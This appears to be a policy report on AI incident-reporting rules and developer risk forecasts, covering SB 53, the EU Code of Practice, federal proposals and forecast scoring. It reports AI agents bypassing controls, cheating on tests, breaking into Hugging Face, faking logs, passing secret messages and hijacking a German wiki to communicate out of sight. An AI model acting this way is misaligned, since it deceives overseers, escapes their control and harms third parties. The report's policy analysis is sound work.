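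**Did the agents deceive OpenAI to get around its controls?** They bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like deception, but they may have been using every available means to finish the task without aiming to mislead anyone. In July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Evidence of concealment came in late August from outside investigators whom OpenAI admitted on limited terms. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faked logs are hard to explain as persistence at a task, so this condition now looks much easier to meet.

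**Did it happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out this behavior?** The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment, and nothing known about the test suggests that it was meant to produce an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was arguably met.

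The incident must have demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest condition to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the damage it could do, and a break-in with no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But one can reasonably argue that the condition was met, because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The agents did both on a small scale. To decide whether an incident is reportable, a developer must therefore judge whether it makes a large-scale version materially more likely, which is close to making a risk forecast.

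All three conditions must hold, so the category is narrower than any one of them suggests. A lawyer who gave each condition an independent 70% chance of being met would put the chance of all three at 34%. Arnold and Llerena also object that the test is circular, because reports are supposed to supply the details an agency needs to judge whether a model deceived its developer or whether risk has increased.

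At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. He spoke before the investigators published their findings about the logs. Those findings strengthen the case for deception but do not settle the question of catastrophic risk, so the state could still reach the same conclusion today.

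OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from a research institute. It is unclear whether EU law required this. The technology news site TNW wrote that the duties in Article 55 begin only when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. But act legal describes the commitments in the Code, which OpenAI has signed, as covering a model's whole life. If TNW and act legal are both right, OpenAI had promised in the Code to report more than the Act required.

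### The German wiki

A second case came to light in September and involved even less visible harm. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months. They made about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, and Reuters established that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

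OpenAI called the episode a case of misalignment, meaning that a model pursued something its developer did not intend. Developers study misalignment and publish papers on it, so when an episode causes no measurable loss, a company can easily treat it as a finding to investigate and write up, rather than an incident to report to an authority within days. The legal definitions do little to discourage this. Nobody had shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, and Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the case.

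The wiki was outside OpenAI's laboratory, and its owner had an interest in knowing who was using it, even though a company might reasonably want to understand strange behavior before announcing it. The agents had also found a way to communicate outside the company's systems, which matters to anyone who relies on those systems to keep agents under control. Both points apply regardless of how much damage the episode caused.

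OpenAI later sent the European Commission an incident report. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed receiving it but would not say when OpenAI sent it. He said such reports must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures a company intends to take. TNW pointed out that whether OpenAI acted without undue delay depends on the date, and that nobody has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. The Code allowed five days if the takeover counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, but no deadline clearly applied if it was only unintended behavior with no concrete result.

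OpenAI also said it was past time for the industry to agree on standards for reporting such events, and promised its own disclosure framework within weeks. A voluntary framework could close this gap if it set a deadline for reporting misalignment that causes no damage, but the company that wrote the framework could also change it.

### Proposals for a wider trigger

The GovAI brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. In the Larkfield example, a rule on near misses would require a report even if a network filter had stopped the agent. A rule on training and evaluation would require the company to report a successful attack even if the model was unreleased. This second rule matters more in Europe, if TNW is right about when Article 55 begins to apply. In California it would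 do little unless legislators also lowered the level of harm that triggers a report.

Arnold and Llerena would instead select incidents by how likely they are to change what governments and the public believe about the risk. They suggest reporting anything unexpected, anything that indicates advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model and loss of control would be reportable even without harm. Deception would be enough to trigger a report but would no longer be necessary. They want an agency to have the power to revise the list, because an event that surprises everyone this year may be routine and well understood two years later. The drawback is that a company cannot always tell in advance what an agency would find informative.

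OpenAI has asked for a narrower change. On 21 August it called on California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company had supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack closely fits this definition. The German wiki incident probably does not, because nobody had shown that the agents took anything confidential. Nor, probably, does the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which did not involve breaking through any security. The monitoring duty may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because it is the only part that would help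 with incidents that developers fail to notice.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had proposed a federal rule before the breach. He introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). His announcement, which appears in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, gives the main terms. The Department of Commerce would decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Their developers would have seven days from discovery to report:

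- attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown
- theft of model weights or unauthorized access to them
- abilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI on its own
- other risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats

For the most serious reports, Commerce would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs. Developers could file a first report in good faith and add to it later.

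Several items on Moran's list are not incidents in the ordinary sense. One is a model gaining the ability to attack a power grid, which a developer would learn from a test before the model had done anything. The bill would therefore require developers to disclose some dangers before harm occurs, but not to estimate when the harm would occur or how likely it is. If Larkfield's tests showed in September that its model could break into critical infrastructure, the company would have seven days to report that result. The bill's announced terms would not clearly cover the March memo that predicted it.

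In October three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published voluntary practices with another definition. Hoefer explains that the practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and so compromises the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The definition requires neither deception nor harm outside the company. A near miss falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An outsider tricking the agent into misbehaving does not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

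These definitions differ most in their treatment of events that injure nobody.

| Trigger | Hugging Face breach | German wiki | Theft of weights by an outsider, nobody hurt | Agent stopped while trying to escape a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as it stands | No, in the state's view | No | No | Only if it meets all the conditions for deception |
| OpenAI's amendment | Yes | Probably not | No | Perhaps |
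| Moran's bill | Probably | Perhaps | Yes | Probably |
| Federal practices (voluntary) | Yes | Probably | No, it is an ordinary cybersecurity incident | Yes, at least as a near miss |

Moran's bill has the widest coverage of the four, but its practical reach is the hardest to predict because Commerce would set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and outside experts.

### Near misses and the risk of too many reports

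The case for collecting near misses is that they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition of an incident. Hoefer argues that a collection of near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, which a single accident cannot. An agency with fifty such reports could learn which safeguards catch agents most often and which ones agents regularly get past. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk fields monitor near misses systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

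The main objection is that a broad trigger would overwhelm the receiving office with trivial reports, because AI models often misbehave in small ways. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In one case, a model asked to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. A law that covered every attempt to get around a restriction might require a report each time a model cheated like this.

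The wording of the law could greatly change how many reports the office receives. Suppose five developers each run 200,000 agent tasks a week, and one task in 1,000 includes an attempt to get around a restriction. If the law covered every attempt, they would file 1,000 reports a week, or 52,000 a year. If it covered only attempts that got past the last barrier or touched an outsider's system, and one attempt in 1,000 did so, they would file 52 a year, few enough for a small staff to read carefully.

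The number also depends on what counts as one incident, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the agents on the German wiki made about 18,000 posts. A separate report for each post would be excessive. The EU Code allows companies to group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest. American laws could do the same.

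Arnold and Llerena would also relax the deadlines. They accept that a few severe incidents need a rapid response, but think many others, such as the Hugging Face breach, could wait for a periodic report. Where a full report would distract engineers from containing the problem, a company could send a simple notice first and the details later. Periodic reporting seems right for near misses, since an agency looking for patterns loses little by receiving them every three months. It seems less suitable for a break-in at another company. Hugging Face spotted the intruder itself, but a company that missed one would need to be warned at once, and an agency that learned of the break-in three months later could not help.

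A spokesperson for the California emergency office defended the narrower approach, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a correct reading of the statute but a weaker argument against changing it, because none of these proposals would make every such incident reportable. If criminals stole payroll data from OpenAI, its models would have played no part, whereas at Hugging Face the AI system was the attacker. The federal practices use this distinction to separate control incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, and a state law could use it too.

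California's current problem is closer to receiving too few reports. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. An office that receives almost no reports cannot tell whether companies have had no serious incidents, have failed to notice them, or have decided that the definition does not apply.

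A more serious problem is that only the developer can see most near misses. The victim of an attack may notice it, as Hugging Face did, but an agent stopped by a filter leaves no trace outside the company. A developer that monitors carefully would therefore report more near misses than one that monitors poorly, and would look less safe. If legislators or customers treated the count as a measure of danger, they would penalize the careful company and give both companies a reason to look less closely, much as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts. A duty to report near misses thus needs minimum standards for monitoring and some assurance that regulators will not treat a long list as proof of bad conduct.

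On this evidence, the strongest case is for requiring prompt reports whenever a developer's agent enters someone else's system without permission, even if no one can show deception or large losses. Such events are rare enough to handle, and the victim may need help quickly. Developers should also have to report near misses inside the company, but only those above a severity threshold, and in batches. No one has measured how many reports such a rule would produce for AI, so legislators should let the agency adjust the threshold after a year or two.

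### Changes since October 2026

Since the start of October, the federal government has pushed for incident reporting through demands and guidance. After Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force then put a defense official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures. The demand may influence companies that want the administration's goodwill, but it does not create a statutory duty to report. Moran's bill would create one, but CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, published on 16 September, described federal legislation of this kind only as introduced.

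The voluntary federal practices could still become legally binding in California for developers that choose to follow them. The state's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal standard in place of the state's own, and that standard can be a guidance document. A developer that chose to follow the guidance would then violate state law if it didn't meet the guidance's terms. The office would first have to decide that the practices are strict enough, which is doubtful if they set no firm deadline.

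New York opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November. California has gone further, though so far only in recommendations, which the governor released on 18 November. They came from a state agency advised by four outside experts. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, they would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services on the report (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). That office had defended the narrow threshold that the recommendations would widen.

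The shorter deadline would not have affected the Hugging Face case, because the definition of a reportable incident did not cover it. If legislators also widen the definition, companies will often need more than 48 hours to establish what their agents did. A brief first notice followed by a fuller report, as in the EU Code, would suit that deadline better.

None of this is law yet. *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that California legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. Until a bill passes, SB 53's 15-day deadline and four incident categories remain in force.

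## Requiring developers to state risk forecasts

Incident rules apply after something has gone wrong, and even the broadest 2026 proposals apply only after a test has found a dangerous capability. A duty to forecast would apply earlier, when the developer only expects the capability to emerge. The closest existing duty is one clause in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted under chairs Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake.

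### The estimate in the EU Code

A company that signs the chapter must write a framework describing how it manages severe risks. Under Measure 1.1, the framework must include "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest risk tier any of the company's existing models has reached. The company makes a separate estimate for each risk it has divided into tiers.

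Each company writes its own tiers, but every tier must be measurable and refer to what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the current model, so that there is always a next tier to give a date for. On a plain reading, a company must also count models that it plans to keep for internal use, because the clause refers to having a model rather than selling one.

The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions". Because the text says "may" rather than "must", a company could probably comply by writing "around the end of 2027". The company must justify its estimate, including the underlying assumptions and uncertainties, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other developers. According to a recital, the AI Office will understand information about future developments as "subject to change", so a company does not break a commitment if its estimate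 turns out to be wrong.

The Code also requires the framework to outline the safeguards each tier would need, so the estimated date shows how long the company has to build them. If a company can foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, it must take measures before going further with that model. Companies must also review the framework at least once a year after releasing a model, and attach a changelog to any update. If Larkfield moved its estimate for the next hacking tier from 2028 to 2026, the AI Office should be able to see the change and the reason for it.

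The public may never see the date when a signatory expects to have a more capable model. Signatories send the full, unredacted framework to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, but they publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may remove anything from the summary that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, which could easily include that date.

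Companies that did not sign do not have to provide such an estimate. They must still comply with the AI Act, but the chairs' statement in *AI Act Documents* describes the chapter as only "a way of complying" with part of the Act.

In March 2026 the European Commission discussed these estimates at the third meeting of a taskforce of signatories. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes the estimate as a proposal, although the Code already contained it. The new idea was for the Commission to use aggregate industry-wide forecasts, including trends in computing capacity, algorithmic efficiency and data supply. These would show how capabilities may develop across the sector, and the AI Office could compare each company's estimate with them.

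### What developers have published

Developers' published frameworks describe dangerous abilities in some detail but include little about when to expect them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets three tiers for hacking. At the third, a model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI gives no date for reaching that tier. The document is a public summary of a fuller framework, so OpenAI may have given the AI Office an unpublished estimate.

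OpenAI also calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and publishes no tiers for that risk. It describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory too. An estimate that refers to a threshold is hard to make, and harder to check, if the company may still change that threshold.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) states that it is "difficult to directly predict the occurrence probabilities" of particular loss-of-control scenarios. That is a fair point about harm, but the Code calls for a forecast of when a model will reach the next tier of capability, which is easier to predict. xAI lists forecasting general trends among its methods and says it reviews risk tiers, but it does not publish those tiers or give a dated estimate.

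Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) comes a little closer. Microsoft tracks capabilities that it believes "could emerge over the short-to-medium term", while noting "uncertainty over which capabilities may emerge and when". The first phrase is a forecast of sorts, but nobody could show it to be wrong, because the medium term has no stated end date and "could" is compatible with almost any probability.

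The developers had a template to follow. METR (2025) published one for frameworks under the Code, with a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". The industry already had ambitions to forecast risks in 2023, when OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* described the company's processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks.

This is weak evidence about compliance, because the Code allows a company to give its estimate only to the AI Office. But it does show that researchers, customers and other governments cannot use these documents to find out when the developers expect to reach the next tier.

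### California's summaries

By contrast, the quarterly summaries on internal use that SB 53 requires from large developers may describe only the present. Larkfield could summarize an assessment without making a forecast by writing in June that it had tested its unreleased model for autonomous hacking and judged the risk of catastrophe to be low under current safeguards.

The March memo might not appear at all. A break-in at an ordinary company falls far short of the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, so Larkfield could argue that the memo assessed only a capability. If the model became able to break into critical infrastructure in September, the next summary would present this ability as new, although the safety team had expected it for six months.

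California does better than the EU on frequency, since a quarterly summary can pick up a change that a yearly review would miss. A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring the summary to include the next capability threshold and the developer's probability of crossing it within six and twelve months. Developers have not asked for this. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) sets out five principles for a federal law, including published frameworks and reports on each new model, none of which mentions forecasts.

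### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast can be right or wrong only if it specifies an event, a date, a probability and a resolution rule, which states in advance who will decide whether the event happened and on what evidence. Larkfield's memo had a date (September) and a probability (60%) but no resolution rule. Its event was also too loose, because "an ordinary company network" could mean a dental practice or a bank.

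A better version would be: "There is a 60% chance that, by 30 September, a Larkfield model will take control of at least five of the ten simulated company networks in a named test. It must do so without human help and within 24 hours for each network. An outside laboratory will run the test in the last week of September on Larkfield's most capable model, released or not." Two people who disagree about AI could still agree in October on whether this forecast came true.

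Developers often leave it open whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that further testing might show that the models had crossed a threshold. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as over a threshold when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached". This caution is sensible, but it makes forecasts ambiguous. If OpenAI had predicted a 20% chance of reaching its third hacking tier by December, and in December could not rule it out, one reader would count the tier as reached and another would not. The resolution rule has to state whether a precautionary classification counts.

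It also has to cover the case in which nobody runs the test. Otherwise a developer could make its forecast of "no" come true by not running the test.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. Write the forecast as a number p between 0 and 1, and write the outcome o as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the square of the difference:

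(p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since a good forecaster who gives 20% to many events should see a fifth of them happen. The average over many forecasts is informative, and a developer can best improve it by stating the probabilities it believes. Suppose Larkfield believes the chance is 60%. If it says so, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If it says 20% to seem safer, its expected score rises to 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.40. The difference, 0.16, is the square of 0.4, the amount by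 which it understated the probability.

The same method works for the probability distributions that the Code allows. Suppose Larkfield gives a 20% chance of reaching the next tier by June, 45% by December and 70% by the following June, and its model reaches it in October. The first forecast scores 0.04, the second 0.30 and the third 0.09, for an average of 0.14. A range such as "between 2027 and 2031" cannot be scored unless the company states how likely the date is to fall within it.

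### Catastrophes and their precursors

Scoring forecasts fails for rare catastrophes, which are the main concern of these laws. Suppose one developer puts the yearly chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. After a year without a catastrophe, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.0001 and 0.000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, and the second developer's is better even if the first developer's estimate was right.

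Each additional year without a catastrophe is only slightly more likely under the lower estimate (0.999 against 0.99), so it would take about 254 such years in a row to favor that estimate by ten to one. A catastrophe would strongly favor the higher estimate, but that evidence would come too late to serve as a warning.

Precursors are events that would probably come before a catastrophe and that happen often enough to be counted. Examples include a model reaching a risk tier and an agent escaping a test environment. Microsoft already checks its most advanced models at least every six months on what it calls leading indicators. These tests measure general abilities such as software engineering and planning. A developer could forecast its next results on tests like these.

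Scoring many forecasts together shows much sooner which forecaster is better. Suppose five developers each forecast four risks with two deadlines a year, which makes 40 forecasts, and each event has a true chance of 30%. A forecaster who always says 30% will beat one who always says 10% if more than eight of the 40 events happen. If the events are independent, this happens about 89% of the time, so one year would usually be enough to identify the better forecaster. In practice, developers use similar methods and their models tend to improve together, so the 40 forecasts would carry less information than 40 independent ones.

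A developer that forecasts the precursors to a catastrophe accurately may still misjudge whether the catastrophe will follow. For example, it might predict to the month when its model will be able to break into a power company, but be wrong about whether anyone will use the model to do so. A forecasting duty is therefore better aimed at when models will gain particular capabilities. Developers could still publish their estimates of catastrophe, but readers should treat these as opinions because nobody can score them.

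### How accurate AI forecasts have been

The best evidence on accuracy comes from outside the companies. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament on risks to humanity with specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The forecasts' Brier scores, which measure error, are 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

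Both groups in the tournament also underestimated progress on other AI benchmarks, so the miss was not isolated. A second study by the institute, published in 2025, found an error in the same direction on a question much closer to the subject of these laws. Experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most of them expected AI to do that only after 2030, but testing showed that an OpenAI model had already done it.

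The second study shows why it is useful to separate a capability from the harm it may cause. Testing showed within months that the predicted date was wrong, but nobody can yet say whether the 1.5% risk estimate was too high or too low.

These results do not measure developers' accuracy. A developer knows how much computing power its next model will use and has seen early scores from the training run, so it should forecast the next six to twelve months more accurately than an outsider. It also has more to gain from a favorable forecast, which is one reason to compare its estimates with those of outside forecasters.

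If capabilities tend to arrive earlier than forecast, a regulator that relies on the forecasts without adjustment will plan for safeguards too late. The Code could correct for this because it requires signatories to add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must take into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", among other uncertainties. A developer that reached each of its last three tiers a year earlier than it forecast would then have reason to prepare a year ahead of its next estimate. This works only if someone keeps the old estimates and compares them with what happened.

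### Vague and self-serving estimates

A developer required to forecast can still make its forecast too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. It predates the 2026 frameworks, but Microsoft's phrase "short-to-medium term" is similarly vague.

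Vagueness is the easier problem to fix. A regulator can supply a form with fields for the event, the date and the probability, and return any form that is incomplete. The Code already requires tiers to be measurable, which partly defines the event to be forecast.

It is harder to stop a developer from skewing its forecast. A company may give an early date for powerful models to attract investors, or a late one to avoid scrutiny. The Code gives signatories some reason to choose a late date, because a signatory that foresees an unacceptable risk in the near term has to act on it. A developer can also set its next tier so high that it can safely answer "not before 2030".

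The Brier score encourages honest forecasts only to the extent that the developer cares about its score. If Larkfield says 20% when it believes 60%, it worsens its score by 0.16 points on average. If an early warning would cost it a $10 million contract, a fee on bad scores would have to exceed $62.5 million per point to make honesty more profitable. A fee that large would also penalize honest companies that were unlucky, and many of them would respond by having their lawyers write the forecast.

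Comparing developers' forecasts is an easier check. If four developers of similar strength expect to reach a certain hacking ability within a year and the fifth says four years, the AI Office can ask the fifth for its reasons, which the Code obliges it to have. This works only if the companies forecast the same event. Each signatory now defines its own tiers, so the Commission would need to add a few common tests. Comparison would also fail if the whole industry's forecasts were biased in the same direction. In that case, a forecast from someone with no commercial interest would help more.

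A disclosure law could also lead a developer to stop writing forecasts. If the law covered only existing forecasts, Larkfield's safety team might give its estimate aloud in a meeting and never write the March memo. Polinsky and Shavell found the same problem with testing, and the remedy is similar. The Code requires signatories to produce an estimate, so a company gains nothing under that clause by not having one.

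### Forecasts that prompt precautions

A forecast can turn out wrong because people acted on it. Suppose Larkfield's managers read the March memo and remove material on software exploits from the training data, and the model then fails the test in September. The 60% forecast scores 0.36, worse than the 0.04 that a 20% forecast would have scored, even though the memo led managers to act as a warning should. A regulator that ranked developers by score would therefore reward teams whose managers ignored their warnings.

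The problem is smaller for forecasts of capabilities than for forecasts of harm. The Code requires companies to define tiers by what a model can do. A filter that blocks hacking requests may prevent an attack, but it does not change the model's tier. Changing or stopping the training does affect a capability forecast, but many other common precautions, such as better security or release to selected customers, do not.

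In such cases, a developer can make conditional forecasts. Larkfield might put the chance at 60% if it continues training as planned and 15% if it removes the exploit material. If it removes the material, only the 15% forecast is scored, so having warned of the higher risk does not hurt the company's score. Its managers can also compare the two forecasts to see how much the precaution is expected to reduce the risk.

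Forecasts for options the developer rejects can't be scored. A developer that wanted to keep the exploit material could claim that removing it would barely help, perhaps by writing 55% instead of 15%, and no later event would contradict the claim. An outside expert would have to examine the reasoning. Scores should therefore be used to adjust safety margins and prompt questions, not to set fines.

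Forecasting a date can also speed up development. Once a company has told investors or a government that it expects an AI capability by June, its engineers may treat June as a target. Filing the forecast confidentially reduces that pressure, but some remains inside the company.

### What a date tells competitors

Developers have a commercial reason to object to publication. Publishing the estimated date of a more capable model gives rivals information about when a training run will finish and how well it is going. A rival that learns it is six months behind may cut its own safety testing to catch up, so disclosure could harm the public as well as the company that disclosed.

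The objection is strong against publishing each company's dates but much weaker against sending them to a regulator. The Code already separates what signatories send to the AI Office from what they publish, and EU confidentiality rules cover what they send. The AI Office could then publish an aggregate for everyone else. If five developers expect to reach a common threshold in 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 months, for example, publishing the median of 18 months would help hospitals and software companies plan their defenses without identifying the leading developer.

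When few companies take part, an aggregate can reveal something about individual forecasts. If the Office published the average, also 18 months, the developer that forecast 12 months could work out that the other four averaged 19.5 and conclude that it was probably ahead. The median would reveal less, and a rounded range such as "one to two years" would reveal even less. If only two or three companies are at the frontier, even a range may reveal too much, and the Office might have to delay publication or include outside forecasts as well.

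### The American precedent on company projections

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates publicly traded companies, faced a similar choice in the 1970s. It had long kept earnings projections out of official filings because it thought investors would rely on them too heavily. Companies gave projections to favored analysts anyway, so large investors had information that small ones lacked.

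In 1973 the SEC announced that it would change its policy, and in 1975 it proposed detailed rules. A company that gave a projection to outsiders would have had to file it with the SEC and keep it up to date. The rules would not have required every company to forecast, so they were closer to a duty to hand over the March memo than to the EU clause. Companies and their lawyers objected that the burden and the risk of lawsuits would lead firms to stop making projections. In 1976 the SEC withdrew most of the plan and said that it would not object to voluntary projections made in good faith and with a reasonable basis.

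The SEC then tried protecting companies that issued forecasts instead of requiring companies to issue them. Under Rule 175, adopted in 1979, a projection in a filing does not count as fraudulent unless someone shows that the company made it without a reasonable basis or not in good faith. Congress went further in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. That act shields forward-looking statements from private lawsuits if the company labels them as such and adds meaningful warnings about what could make them wrong. It also shields a statement if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) studied technology and pharmaceutical firms and found that more of them issued forecasts after the act passed, and that they issued them more often.

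This history supports a voluntary system with a safe harbor less than it first appears to, because such a system had two advantages in finance that it would lack in AI. Investors want earnings forecasts and reward companies that give them, whereas the people whom an AI agent might harm are often not customers and have no such influence. Earnings forecasts can also be checked against the audited accounts that companies must later publish. A developer's forecast that its model will reach a given tier of hacking ability has no comparable check unless the law requires the test.

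The safe harbor itself transfers better. An AI developer's main legal fear is probably that its forecast will be used as evidence against it. If Larkfield writes that its model has a 60% chance of being able to break into company networks by September, the billing firm's lawyers will argue that Larkfield foresaw the attack in July. A safe harbor could protect developers from penalties for good-faith forecasts that turn out wrong. It should not excuse a developer that made an alarming forecast and then did nothing, since that would protect the conduct the forecast was meant to prevent.

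SB 53 already contains a version of the first promise. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. That is close to Rule 175 and a better model than the 1995 act. Several American courts have read the act to protect even a statement that the speaker knew to be false, provided that the warnings were good enough. An AI rule on those terms would let a developer file a number it did not believe, followed by a page of caveats. (A law that made American companies publish forecasts could also face a free-speech challenge.)

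The SEC still requires public companies to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect their results, though they need not predict those results. An AI law could similarly require developers to report trends in their models' capabilities without having to forecast them. If Larkfield's last four models had taken over 5%, 12%, 26% and 41% of the networks in a standard hacking test, it would have to report those figures with their dates, and the regulator or an outside forecaster could extend the trend. Because the figures are facts, they are harder to skew and easier to audit than a probability.

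But past scores don't reflect what only the developer knows. If Larkfield's next model will use ten times as much computing power, its score may be much higher than the past trend suggests, and a regulator would learn this only by asking Larkfield what it expects.

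## Duties for evaluators, forecasters and other outside parties

Outside parties can check a developer's account of its own risks, and they already supply much of what the public knows. GovAI points out that the AI incidents of 2026 came to light through independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had broken into, and developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions had reporting laws. A law could require outside parties to disclose what they know. But some of them know it only because a developer gave them access, which it might stop doing if they had to publish.

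### What each outsider can see and say

Evaluators, the outside specialists whom developers invite to test their models, usually see the most of any outside party. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It also received non-public information, including how the companies used those models. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control, according to a summary in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

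A duty to speak would matter most when an evaluator finds an urgent danger to a third party. Suppose a contractor testing Larkfield's model in July had noticed the agent inside the hospital billing firm's servers. A confidentiality agreement might have stopped the contractor from calling the firm. A law could override the agreement for that call only.

An auditor checks a company's records against its promises or legal duties, and so may see internal decisions that a model tester never sees. The company normally receives the audit report and decides who else reads it, unless a law requires the company to publish it.

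A company harmed by an AI agent can examine its own logs and publish what it likes, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI came forward, but it cannot see which model attacked it or what instructions the model had. Its evidence is still valuable because the developer does not control it. For example, Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents on 13 July, and investigators could compare that date with OpenAI's records. Requiring victims to send an authority a short technical notice could help protect the next target, but a long report would burden a company that is still repairing the damage.

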